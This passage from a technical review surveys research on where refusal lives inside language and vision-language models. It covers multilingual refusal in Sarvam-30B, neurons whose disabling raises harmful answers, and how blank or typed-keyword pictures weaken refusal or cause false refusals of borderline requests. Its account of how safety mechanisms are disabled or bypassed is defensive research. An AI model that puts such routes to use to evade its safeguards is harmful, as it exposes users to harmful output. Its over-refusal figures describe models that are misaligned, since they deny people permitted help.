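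Patching at the first token of the reply can miss a refusal that starts with a few neutral words. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026), in *Translation Heads*, solved the equivalent problem for translation. They fed both runs the same correct answer token by token, and patched at the position $i$ where the two runs' predictions differed most:

$$i^* = \arg\max_i\ D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid c, y_{<i})\ \|\ P(\cdot \mid \tilde c, y_{<i})\big)$$

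Here $c$ and $\tilde c$ are the two prompts and $y_{<i}$ is the answer so far. Lasnier and colleagues also found that the attention heads most important for choosing the output language were mostly different from those most important for preserving meaning. Copying only the meaning-preserving heads might therefore let researchers test a translated request without switching the reply to English.

Patching removes refusal more easily than it restores it, so failing to restore refusal in a translated run by patching one position is weak evidence that the layer doesn't matter. In *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5 7B two-option questions with an instruction either to answer or to withhold the answer. Copying the activations at a single position from the answering run into the refusing run made the model answer correctly every time at the best layers.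 Copying a single position the other way never produced a refusal, but copying the last three positions at layer 16 raised refusals from 0% to 84%. The researchers found a similar asymmetry with harmful requests.

### Estimating each part's contribution

Patching every head and expert separately takes many runs, so researchers often use attribution to choose candidates first. Before a model picks a token, it gives every possible token a score, called a logit. Since the components add their outputs to the residual stream, one can split the logit of a refusal token $t$ into contributions. If component $c$ adds the vector $o_c$, and $u_t$ is the direction that raises the token's logit $\ell_t$, then direct logit attribution gives the component

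$$\text{direct}_c = u_t^{\top} o_c$$

apart from a final rescaling. Gradient-times-activation instead asks how the logit would respond to a small change in the component's output, including any effect through later layers:

$$\text{total}_c = o_c^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial o_c}$$

Direct attribution and gradient-times-activation disagree when a component affects the refusal logit through other components. Suppose a head at layer 10 writes a signal, and an MLP at layer 15 responds in proportion to it, adding 4 points to the refusal logit. Direct attribution assigns 4 points to the MLP and none to the head, while gradient-times-activation assigns 4 to each. But gradients describe only small changes, so if the MLP has already reached its maximum response, the head's gradient is near zero even though removing the head would remove all 4 points.

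Direct attribution also becomes less reliable further from the output. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this is why earlier studies found damage-compensating components only in late layers.

### Where Sarvam-30B registers harm and where it writes refusals

In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Ramakrishna Kompella and Aadit Mahajan (2026) traced refusal in Sarvam-30B, an open reasoning model for English and the major Indian languages. They used attribution and steering, but not patching between languages. Sarvam-30B is a mixture-of-experts model with 19 layers, numbered 0 to 18. Every layer except the first has 128 small networks (experts) in place of a single MLP and sends each token to 6 of them.

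Kompella and Mahajan used 100 harmful requests, each with a harmless counterpart, in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. A probe could identify the language with 99.6% accuracy at layer 1, compared with 17% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 40% at layer 11 and returned to 96% by layer 18.

In the layers where the language of a request was hardest to identify, the model represented harmfulness similarly across languages. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction for each language from the difference in means between harmful requests and their harmless twins. At layer 11, the cosine similarity was 0.95 between Indian languages and 0.90 between those languages and English. But the English direction was longer (37.4, compared with 22 to 25 for the Indian languages), so harmful and harmless requests were further apart in English. This fits the lower harmfulness scores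 that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages.

Kompella and Mahajan computed the refusal direction as the difference in activations between runs that ended in refusal and runs that ended in compliance, measured where the model gives its verdict. Its length grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, and its cosine similarity with the harmfulness direction never exceeded 0.10 in absolute value. They conclude that the model detects harm in the middle layers and encodes the refusal later, along a different direction.

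The near-right angle shows only that the two directions have little in common, because unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. The two directions also come from different token positions, which could explain some of the difference. Layer 18 has unusually large activations, so some of the growth in length may be unrelated to refusal.

The steering results are stronger evidence that the two are connected, but only over time. The researchers first added the harmfulness direction at layer 10 in a single pass, and then read off the log-probability of a refusal token at later layers as though each were the last:

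| Layer | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 (output) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability of refusal | +1.70 | +1.62 | +0.62 | −1.31 |

The effect had disappeared by the output. Adding the direction again for every token the model generated made it refuse 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered in Indian languages (95% interval 50% to 78%), but only 4% of harmless requests. Adding a random direction of the same length changed the response to about 13% of the harmful ones.

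Kompella and Mahajan infer that refusal takes shape over the course of the reply and that a single pass cannot produce it. But the single-pass test may have been too demanding. Without steering, the refusal token's log-probability at the output was about −38, a probability of roughly one in 50 million billion. A reasoning model writes out its thoughts before it answers, so it might have been about to start on those thoughts whether or not it would go on to refuse.

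The model's reasoning also complicates the comparison between languages. Even when the request was in an Indian language, 90% to 95% of the characters in the reasoning were from the basic Latin set. Much of the processing that led to the verdict therefore came after text that was probably English.

### The parts that promote and oppose refusal

The researchers then applied both attribution methods to requests that the model refused. With gradient-times-activation, only the last layer had scores far from zero. Its expert block promoted refusal (+9.5) and its attention block opposed it (−8.9). Direct attribution gave these blocks the same signs (+2.5 and −2.0), but the expert block at layer 17 had a score larger in magnitude than either (−3.0), so the methods agree only partly. Among the experts, the main contributors were the shared expert at layer 18, which processes every token, and a few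 experts at layers 15 and 16.

Kompella and Mahajan listed, for each language, the ten experts in each layer whose use correlated most with harm. They measured the overlap between English and each Indian language as the number of experts on both lists divided by the number on either list. The average overlap was 0.43 at layer 11, equivalent to sharing six of the ten experts, and 0.03 at layer 18, about what random lists would give. They suggest that a shared signal of harm is eventually routed to different experts in each language, which could explain why refusal fails in one language and not another.

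The fall may have a simpler explanation. If harm barely affects which experts the model chooses at layer 18, each list of ten will be mostly noise, and the lists will not overlap, whichever languages are compared. Expert choice can also be a poor guide to what controls refusal. *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) tested whether steering works better when researchers pick its direction from experts chosen more often for harmful prompts, and found a clear improvement in only one of its models.

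The attribution scores come from requests that the model refused, so they show which blocks contribute to a refusal but only partly show where refusal fails. Comparing the same blocks in an English run that ends in refusal and a Hindi run that does not would show which contribution is missing in Hindi.

### What each repair costs

Kompella and Mahajan tested several ways to restore refusal and used perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text, to measure how much each one damaged the model. In this table, 1 means no change in perplexity.

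| Change to the model | Answered harmful requests that became refusals | Relative perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Halve the attention block's output at layer 18 | 54% | 1.09 |
| Reduce it to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Double the expert block's output at layer 18 | 50% | 2.16 |
| Triple the shared expert's output at layer 18 | 0% | 23.7 |
| Edit the eight attention heads with the highest scores | 3% | 1.01 |
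| Disable the top four heads | 0% | 0.94 |
| Add the harmfulness direction at layer 10 for every token | 65% | Not measured |

Of the repairs that worked, weakening the part that opposes refusal did the least damage, and the model then refused only 1 of 35 harmless requests. Strengthening the part that promotes refusal damaged the model's writing. Doubling the expert block produced a 50% refusal rate, but this comes from only six cases, and the replies were degraded. Editing individual heads did not raise refusals above the 3% that occurred without the edits, although most of the replies in that test were cut off before the model had refused or complied.

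The estimates of the repairs' side effects are rough. The researchers used different sets of requests for different repairs, and they measured perplexity only on English Wikipedia text, so the effect on Hindi or Tamil is unknown. A language model assigned most of the refusal labels. It agreed with a search for refusal phrases on 38 of 39 sampled replies, but people did not check the labels at scale.

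Steering at layer 10 restored 65% of refusals in the main test, but 80% in a separate comparison of layers at the same strength. In that comparison, steering restored 87% at layer 5, 93% at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. All five figures except the 29% are multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 requests per layer. With so few requests, the 80% has a 95% interval of roughly 55% to 93%, so chance could explain the difference between the two layer 10 results. The drop after layer 10 is larger and less likely to be due to chance.

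Some of the pattern recurred in Qwen3-30B-A3B, another mixture-of-experts model, which complied with 28% of harmful requests in the Indian languages and 7% in English. Gradient-times-activation again identified a late expert block that promoted refusal (+10.2 at layer 47) and an attention block that opposed it (−10.2 at layer 40). Direct attribution assigned attention almost no role, which would be expected if the layer 40 block affects refusal through later layers.

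Weakening that attention block also left perplexity unchanged, but Kompella and Mahajan report no recovery rate for it. Strengthening the expert blocks raised refusals by at most 24 points, to 59%, before the output broke down. The version of Qwen they tested does not reason before answering, so they could not use it to test the claim that refusal builds up during the reply. Their evidence for that claim comes only from Sarvam-30B.

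### Neurons that several languages share

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that support refusal in more than one language. For each language, they rank neurons by how differently the neurons respond to harmful and harmless material, then select those ranked near the top in several languages. They disable these shared neurons and check whether the model answers more harmful requests.

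Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, searched the attention weights and kept the neurons that another language shares with English, fewer than 0.3% of the total. Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, searched the MLPs for pathways, meaning linked neurons in neighbouring layers, because they consider single neurons too isolated to explain refusal. Xie, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Kernel*, also searched the MLPs, but gave English no special role and kept the 0.12% to 0.15% of outputs that ranked highly in all six of their languages.

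The table gives the share of MultiJail requests that drew harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Study | Model | Unchanged | Random neurons disabled | Shared neurons disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 22.1% | 23.1% | 34.0% |
| Zhang, Xie and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 36.5% | 40.7% |
| Miao and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 43.9% | 44.1% | 79.0% |
| Miao and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 43.9% | 41.1% | 53.7% |
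| Xie and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 16.4% | 17.6% | 69.1% |
| Xie and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 26.5% | 24.2% | 71.6% |

The unchanged rates differ mainly because the teams averaged over different languages, so the increases are more informative. In every case, the shared neurons mattered more than random ones. The teams have members in common, so these are not three independent confirmations.

The increases are also very uneven. In Llama, disabling the shared neurons added about 6 points, while disabling all the safety neurons found in each language added 36, although Zhang, Xie and colleagues describe the damage in the two cases as comparable. In their results, most of the effect seems to come from neurons that a language does not share with English. Xie and colleagues found the opposite, with the shared part producing about 90% of the full effect.

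One reason may be that the methods pick out different steps. Xie and colleagues ranked neurons by their activity while the model read harmful and harmless prompts, which favours neurons involved in recognising harm. Miao and colleagues ranked them by their contribution to the words of a refusal, which favours neurons involved in writing it. Each team searched only attention or only the MLPs, so the results cannot show which of the two matters more. Disabling a pathway means disabling its neurons, so the test does not show that the links between them matter. Testing the links would require a comparison with disabling equally important neurons that are not linked.

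Xie and colleagues also tried the reverse test. They averaged the shared neurons' activity during English and Chinese refusals and added this average while the model processed other languages. The share of harmful answers fell from 20.2% to 12.0% in Qwen3-8B, but only from 36.0% to 30.7% in Llama. They did not run this test on benign requests.

*When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) is the best comparison with Sarvam-30B for where sharing between languages occurs. Upadhyaya and Sikdar used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of them active at once, and looked for features that predict harmful or harmless replies in eight languages. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, languages shared these features most in the middle layers, but the features predicted replies best in late layers. In Llama and Qwen, the late features also lay close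 to those that mark the prompt's language, and disabling them could change the language of the reply. In Gemma, the two kinds of feature were largely separate. The middle layers thus look similar in these models and Sarvam-30B, but the later steps depend on language more in some models than in others.

### Why disabling a component may change nothing

Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 6, and a request scores 10. Removing an attention head that contributes 3 points lowers the score to 7, so the model still refuses. Measuring the score as well as the reply would reveal the head's role in the refusal.

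Disabling a component may barely change even the score if other components compensate. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, illustrate this with GPT-2 small, an early language model, and a task in which it has to name the person who receives a drink. Three attention heads contribute most to producing the correct name. Disabling all three reduces the correct name's lead over the wrong one, initially 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads take over. Disabling the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

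Attribution on the intact model can miss such backups, because they do little until the main heads are gone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure how much more a component $u$ matters once the main set $S$ is missing:

$$\text{growth}_u = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S\; -\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S$$

Ranking heads by this growth identified the known backups with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best attribution method on the intact model.

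Ahmad and colleagues dispute that anything switches on. In their account, some components push against a signal all the time, and when the signal weakens, so does the push. They varied the strength $\lambda$ of a signal that helps four models judge statements true or false, and found that the contribution of most related components followed a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

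Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 had a slope $\gamma$ clearly different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, which makes them counterweights. The team had selected components linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. In Qwen3-8B, Miao and colleagues found that disabling all the pathways they had identified raised harmful answers to 77.4%, slightly less than the 79.0% from disabling only the shared ones. Counterweights could also explain this result, if some of the other pathways worked against refusal.

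In Sarvam-30B, disabling the four highest-scoring heads restored no refusals, while halving the whole attention block at layer 18 restored 54%. The four heads may have been the wrong ones, or the replies may have been too short to judge. Other heads in the same layer may also have compensated for the disabled ones, which halving the whole block would have largely prevented. Disabling the four heads together with each remaining head in turn would help distinguish these explanations, if the replies were long enough to judge.

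## Images in place of words

Many chat models accept pictures as well as text, so a request can also reach the language model as an image. A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors. A connector converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for text tokens. The language model then processes the converted vectors, or visual tokens, together with the user's words.

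*Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap* (Yang, Stice and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers typically build such a model. They start with a finished language model and first train only the connector, on captioned pictures. Then they train all the parts together on questions and instructions. Most of the model's safety training therefore happens before these steps, on text alone.

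Three swaps test different parts of this chain:

| Swap | What the language model receives | What it mainly tests |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant picture to a written request | The same words, plus visual tokens that have nothing to do with them | Whether the presence of a picture changes refusal |
| Draw the text as a picture | The words as visual tokens | Whether the encoder and connector can read the words, and then the later steps |
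| Replace a picture with a caption | The picture's content as text tokens | Whether the language model refuses the same content when it arrives as words |

Drawing text adds a picture and captioning removes one, so neither result is clear without knowing what a picture does by itself.

### The effect of a blank picture

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, measured this by attaching the same blank white picture to every request. Each request still appeared in full as text, and because the picture was always the same, it could not carry information about any particular request. They used three sets of 100 harmless requests: neutral instructions, borderline requests that sound harmful, and requests on the same topics as a set of harmful ones. The table gives the share of requests that each model refused, without and with the picture.

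| Model | Neutral | Borderline | Same topics as harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 3% → 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 4% → 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 11% → 18% |

A benign test set of only neutral instructions would have missed most of this effect. In Claude and GPT-4o mini, the picture did not change refusals of neutral requests but raised refusals of borderline ones by 51 and 34 points, respectively. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, refusals of borderline requests did not rise.

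The borderline requests covered only deception and harassment, because the benchmark file was sorted by category. The researchers repeated the test on the three affected models with 30 requests from each of the benchmark's ten categories. Of the 30 combinations of model and category, 17 showed a significant effect even after a very strict correction for multiple tests.

The picture also reduced harmful answers. On 100 harmful requests from the same benchmark, Claude's share of harmful answers fell from 18% to 0%, Flash-Lite's from 11% to 5% and GPT-4o mini's from 6% to 1%. The picture thus seems to have made these models more cautious about anything sensitive, with many more false refusals as a result. If one request in a hundred were harmful and the rest were borderline, Claude would wrongly refuse about 280 more requests for each harmful answer it avoided.

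The same blank picture made other models less safe. It raised the share of harmful answers from 48% to 81% in Pixtral 12B, an open model from Mistral, and by 39 points in LLaVA 1.5 7B, an older open model. The effect can appear suddenly within one model family. Refusals of borderline requests rose by 8 points in Qwen2-VL 7B and 1 point in Qwen2.5-VL 7B, neither significant, and then by 28 points in Qwen3-VL 8B.

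The effect can also depend on how the request is encoded. Zhang, Feng and colleagues sent Qwen3-VL harmful requests encoded in four ways. Adding the picture lowered the share of harmful answers for three encodings, significantly for two of them. It raised the share for the fourth by 10 percentage points, which was just short of statistical significance.

### Length, wording and the serving system

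A picture makes the input longer, and models might refuse more for that reason alone. Qwen3-VL turns small, medium and large blank pictures into 64, 256 and 2,304 visual tokens. To test whether length mattered, Zhang, Feng and colleagues padded the written requests with a neutral sentence until they had added about as many text tokens. The model refused 47%, 50% and 54% of borderline requests with padding, and 54% with neither padding nor a picture. With the pictures it refused 73%, 76% and 86%, so length does not explain the increase in refusals in this model.

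To test the effect of wording, researchers independently varied whether a picture was attached and whether the system message mentioned one. With the mention held constant, the picture still raised Qwen3-VL's refusals by 20 points. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, wording alone raised refusals. With no picture attached, the model refused 14% of borderline requests. A system message telling it to respond to the text of the request raised this to 24%, and one that also mentioned "any file attached" raised it to 40%. Replacing "file" with "image" made no difference.

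Asking a model to ignore the picture is not a reliable control. The instruction removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in the three models that reacted to the blank picture. It raised refusals from 14% to 47% in Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not reacted.

To check whether a company's filters caused the effect, the researchers ran Gemma 3 12B both through a commercial host and on their own servers. Refusal rates differed by at most 3 points between the two, and the picture added 7 points on both. This is a weak test, because a moderate difference between the systems would be about as large as the 7-point effect. Qwen3-VL is better evidence, because it showed increases of 28 to 32 points in three separate runs on the researchers' own servers, without any filter. They had picked it for follow-up because it stood out among five open models, but a chance result would probably not have recurred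 twice.

Tests of requests in pictures therefore need a control that pairs the written request with an irrelevant picture, just as cipher tests need a template arm. The irrelevant picture should resemble the real one, because its colour, size and content can change how often a model refuses. Flash-Lite refused 22 points more often when the blank picture was black instead of white, and Qwen3-VL refused 16 points more often with a large blank picture than with a small one. Claude refused 28 points more often with a picture of a harmless typed sentence than with a blank one of the same size, but the difference was only 1 point for GPT-4o mini.

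### Text drawn as a picture

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, provide early results for drawn text. They used MM-SafetyBench, a collection that presents each harmful request as plain text and in three picture forms: a computer-generated scene, the harmful keywords in type, or both together. In the picture forms, the accompanying words are mostly harmless and refer to the picture. These are the results for LLaVA 1.5 7B in eight categories of harm:

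| Form of the request | Harmless replies |
|---|---|
| Plain text | 81.9% |
| Generated scene | 85.0% |
| Typed keywords | 48.1% |
| Scene with typed keywords | 48.8% |

(The paper prints 31.7% and 32.1% as the last two averages, but its results for the eight categories average 48.1% and 48.8%.)

Some of the harmless replies to scenes were probably misreadings, so the result for scenes is less reassuring than it looks. In one of the paper's examples, LLaVA mistook a scene generated from a request about hacking for an ordinary computer project and gave harmless advice about it. When the image showed the typed keywords, LLaVA interpreted the request correctly and began to help. The encoder and connector had evidently passed on the words, so the failure came at a later step.

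Pictures of typed keywords had a similar effect in all five models that Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested for *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*. They raised the share of replies without a refusal phrase by 19 to 25 points over plain text. Neither team tested the plain text with a blank picture, so the increase includes any effect of adding a picture at all. The wording also differs, because the plain request names the harmful act and the request with a picture only refers to it.

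### Replacing the picture with a caption

Gou and colleagues also tested requests with the picture removed. They used VLSafe, a set of 1,110 requests in which the text is harmful and the picture is harmless and unnecessary. Four of the five models gave harmless replies to only about 20% of these requests with the picture, and to nearly 100% without it. The language model could therefore still refuse such requests, but the picture interfered with refusal.

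A repair called ECSO also covers requests that need the picture. The model answers as usual, then judges whether its answer is harmful. If so, it writes a caption of the picture tailored to the user's question and answers again, using the caption in place of the picture. On VLSafe, this raised LLaVA's share of harmless replies by 71.3 percentage points, to 91.8%.

If the picture caused the failures, putting it back should undo most of the improvement. When Gou and colleagues supplied the picture along with the caption, the share fell only to 85.6%, so about 65 of the 71 points of improvement remained. Putting the picture back lowered the share more on MM-SafetyBench, where the harmful content is in the picture. The second prompt also tells the model to answer in a "HARMLESS and ETHICAL way", and this instruction may account for much of the improvement. A cleaner test would send the caption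 with no safety instruction.

Zou and colleagues used captions to measure what changes inside the model. For harmful and harmless requests with pictures, they made a text version by replacing each picture with a caption. The modality shift $m$ is the difference between the activations for the two versions at the last input token. They compared it with $s$, the mean activation for harmless text minus the mean for harmful text, which is a harmfulness direction with its sign reversed:

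$$m = x_{\text{picture}} - x_{\text{caption}}, \qquad s = \mu_{\text{harmless text}} - \mu_{\text{harmful text}}$$

If $m$ points the same way as $s$, the picture makes the request look more harmless. The average shift had a cosine similarity with $s$ above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank pictures also moved harmful requests towards the harmless side.

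Probes gave a similar result in LLaVA 1.5 7B and MiniGPT-4 7B. In the middle layers, a probe trained and tested on the text versions was about 90% accurate. Applied to the versions with pictures, it labelled about 95% of the harmless requests as harmless, but also about 70% of the harmful ones. A shift towards the harmless side would cause this error, but a simple shift cannot explain why a new probe trained on the versions with pictures was only about 65% accurate, since a new probe can adjust to a shift. Either these models extracted little information about harm from the pictures, or they stored it in a way that a linear probe misses.

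The team's repair, ShiftDC, removes the part of the shift that lies along $s$:

$$x' = x_{\text{picture}} - \frac{m^{\top}s}{\lVert s \rVert^2}\,s$$

It lowered the share of typed-keyword requests that LLaVA did not refuse from 69.3% to 39.7%. This supports the idea that the position along $s$ affects refusal. It is weaker evidence that the model had recognised harm in the picture. Multiplying out the formula gives

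$$s^{\top}x' = s^{\top}x_{\text{caption}}$$

so the repaired activation has exactly the caption's score along $s$. Zou and colleagues show that harmful and harmless requests separate clearly after the repair, but the captions supply at least some of that separation.

The repaired model also refused more than it did with plain text, where 49.2% of the requests got through. A caption written with the harmful question in mind may make the danger more explicit than the original request did. Captions can also understate the danger. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* that captions leave out details such as the subtle alterations some attackers make to pictures.

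Jiang and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of individual visual tokens instead of using captions, and measure how far this can move a request towards the harmful side. The 100 harmful requests moved considerably further than the 100 harmless ones. The harmless requests came from an ordinary benchmark of visual questions, so the gap could partly reflect the difference in topic.

### Drift away from the range of text

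A simpler explanation is that pictures move activations out of the range covered by safety training. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, using five versions of each VLSafe request. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe reply.

| Version | LLaVA 1.5 7B | LLaVA 1.5 13B | ShareGPT4V |
|---|---|---|---|
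| Written request only | 1.9% | 0.7% | 4.1% |
| With a caption | 5.5% | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| With a blank picture | 56.9% | 38.5% | 52.4% |
| With the picture blurred by noise | 57.2% | 32.9% | 55.3% |
| With the original picture | 61.5% | 31.8% | 57.1% |

In LLaVA 7B, the blank picture accounts for 55 points of the 60-point difference between the written request and the original version. What the picture shows hardly matters here, which makes sense because the harmful content is in the words.

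When Liu and colleagues plotted the activations at the last token of the input, the versions with pictures formed a separate group from the versions without. This shows that the model represents the two kinds of input differently, as any model that uses pictures must. Their repair, CMRM, tests whether the difference affects refusal. It estimates the effect of a meaningless picture and takes it away:

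$$h' = h_{\text{picture}} + \alpha\,(h_{\text{text}} - h_{\text{meaningless}})$$

The version that computes this separately for each request reduced LLaVA 7B's rate of unsafe replies from 61.5% to 3.2%. The model's scores on two general tests fell by about 2 points each.

For a request with a blank picture, the repair is close to the activation patching described in the previous section. If the meaningless picture is the same blank one and $\alpha$ is 1, the two picture terms cancel, leaving only $h_{\text{text}}$, the activations from the text-only run. The model should then behave as it does without a picture. It did, giving 1.2% unsafe replies compared with 1.9% for the written request. The result with real pictures is more informative because the repair leaves their content in place. But VLSafe can show only that removing the effect of a picture restores refusal of harmful words, not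 whether the model would refuse harmful content that it has to find in the picture.

### The gap that pretraining leaves

Yang and colleagues traced the drift to the connector's training. They measured how differently visual and text tokens are distributed across a model's layers, and compared this modality gap with the share of unsafe replies to 750 harmful requests with pictures. Across a handful of open models, the share of unsafe replies had a correlation of 0.71 with the gap after all training and 0.78 with the gap after the connector's pretraining. The two gaps correlated with each other at 0.93.

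These correlations are weak evidence, because with only five models a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. The correlation between the two gaps is significant, which supports the claim that the gap arises in pretraining and persists, but the correlation between the gap and safety is not.

Their intervention is a better test. In LLaVA, visual tokens initially lay more than 30 times as far from text tokens as text tokens lay from each other. The researchers added a term to the pretraining loss that penalises this distance:

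$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}} + \alpha\,\frac{1}{mn}\sum_{a=1}^{m}\sum_{b=1}^{n}\lVert v_a - t_b\rVert^2$$

Here $v_a$ and $t_b$ are the visual and text tokens of one picture and its caption, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{caption}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the caption. The training used no examples of harmful requests or refusals. Unsafe replies fell by up to 16.3 points in LLaVA, and general performance stayed about the same.

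This suggests that the gap is one cause of the failures. But the largest reduction on any benchmark was far smaller than the one Liu and colleagues achieved by correcting activations directly, though the two teams used different requests. Narrowing the gap at the connector may not remove all the drift that matters later. Yang and colleagues found that combining their training with other defences improved safety further, as one would expect if the training fixes only part of the problem.

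### Crossing a boundary that still works

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MMALIGNER*, ask whether the refusal mechanism is missing when a picture is present, or intact but not triggered. They took 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, each as text and with a picture. Two commercial models compared the versions and classified at least 97% of the pairs as having the same intent.

The researchers computed a refusal direction $\hat d$ from text alone, as the mean activation for harmful requests that the model refused minus the mean for harmless ones. They then took 20 harmless inputs with pictures and pushed each one along $\hat d$ until the model refused. The median push, $\tau$, marks the boundary, and a request lies inside it when

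$$\hat d^{\top}(x - \mu_{\text{harmless, picture}}) > \tau$$

| Model | Refused, text | Refused, with picture | Inside the boundary, text | Inside the boundary, with picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 41.6% | 0.6% | 31.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 30.4% | 4.0% | 31.8% | About 0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 82.0% | 49.8% | 91.6% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 76.2% | 49.3% | 89.0% | 51.9% |

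The share inside the boundary follows the refusal rate quite closely. Pushing 50 other harmless inputs by $\tau$ along $\hat d$ made the four models refuse 68% to 92% of them. A push of the same size in the opposite direction led to refusals in at most 8% of cases, and a push at a right angle in at most 18%. The models can therefore still refuse when a picture is present, and a direction found in text still controls whether they do.

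Only the direction of the boundary is derived from text, though the paper describes the whole boundary that way. The researchers estimated the threshold $\tau$ separately for inputs with pictures, because the amount of steering needed for refusal differed. The picture may therefore move the requests, the threshold or both. As in the language studies, steering a model into refusing doesn't show that it had recognised harm.

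The replies are some evidence that the models understood the requests. Another model classified the replies that weren't refusals, and judged that 83% to 98% of them addressed the harmful request at least in part. However, only 25% of these replies from LLaVA-NeXT addressed it fully. All the percentages for LLaVA-NeXT are multiples of one sixteenth, so they may come from very few replies.

The repair, MMAligner, retrains a model on 200 pairs so that harmful requests with pictures move just inside the boundary and harmless ones stay where they are. On MM-SafetyBench, all four models then refused at least 99% of the harmful requests, and scores on two general tests fell by less than 2% on average. The diagnosis doesn't fully explain this gain. LLaVA had refused only 42% of the same requests as text, so restoring its old behaviour would have brought its refusal rate to about 42%. The training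 evidently taught the models to refuse requests they would previously have answered in any form. The general tests contain few borderline requests, the kind on which the blank picture caused most false refusals.

The team also ran the three earlier repairs on MM-SafetyBench. These are the refusal rates:

| Model | No repair | ECSO | CMRM | ShiftDC | MMAligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 25.4% | 15.7% | 37.6% | 39.3% | 100% |
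| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 29.2% | 21.1% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 99.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 36.5% | 51.2% | 73.1% | 74.2% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 61.3% | 55.1% | 63.5% | 64.8% | 100% |

On LLaVA, CMRM did much worse than it had on VLSafe. This fits the idea that correcting for the presence of a picture helps less when the harm is in the picture. But the comparison may not be fair to the older methods. Zhang, Li and colleagues describe CMRM and ShiftDC as corrections along one fixed direction, although ShiftDC and the better version of CMRM compute a new correction for every input. The two also score almost the same throughout, which would be surprising for methods that differ so much. In this test, both lowered scores on a general benchmark by more than 20%, although their developers had reported little loss.

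The starting refusal rates are also puzzling. LLaVA refused 0.6% of the 972 requests in the earlier analysis but 25.4% of a 772-request subset here, which is impossible unless the team changed the prompts or how it counted refusals.

### When every picture looks like a refusal

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, found what seems to be the opposite problem. They computed a refusal direction from harmful text requests that the models refused and harmless ones that they answered. They then asked three newer open models to describe safe and unsafe pictures. In Gemma 3 4B, activations for both kinds of picture lay strongly towards refusal. Amplifying this signal at one layer made the model refuse to describe 96.4% of the safe pictures.

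Researchers suspected that the activations for all pictures share a component. They estimated it by averaging the activations for plain pictures in random colours, then subtracted this average from every activation, a step called centring. After centring, the activations for unsafe pictures lay towards refusal and those for safe pictures lay towards compliance.

It is easy to misread this result, because centring doesn't add any information about harm. Subtracting the same vector $\mu$ from two activations leaves the difference between their projections unchanged:

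$$\hat r^{\top}(x_{\text{unsafe}}-\mu) - \hat r^{\top}(x_{\text{safe}}-\mu) = \hat r^{\top}x_{\text{unsafe}} - \hat r^{\top}x_{\text{safe}}$$

Centring raises the separation score that D'Incà and colleagues report because the score uses cosine similarity, which depends on an activation's length as well as its projection. Suppose an unsafe picture has a projection of 53, a safe one has 48, and both activations have a length of 100. The cosines are 0.53 and 0.48. If centring subtracts 50 from each projection and shortens both activations to 5, the cosines become 0.6 and −0.4. The projections still differ by 5, so a classifier with a suitable threshold would have worked equally well before centring. Centring provides a useful zero point, so this is another case of a shifted threshold, like the one Aziz and colleagues found across languages.

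The repair, called MARS, pushes an activation towards refusal only if its centred projection is positive, so it depends on where zero is set. Removing the centring step tests the diagnosis directly. The table gives the harm gap between unsafe and safe pictures in percentage points.

| Model | No steering | MARS without centring | MARS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18 | 22 | 42 |
| Molmo2 8B | 0 | −2 | 61 |
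| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11 | 9 | 60 |

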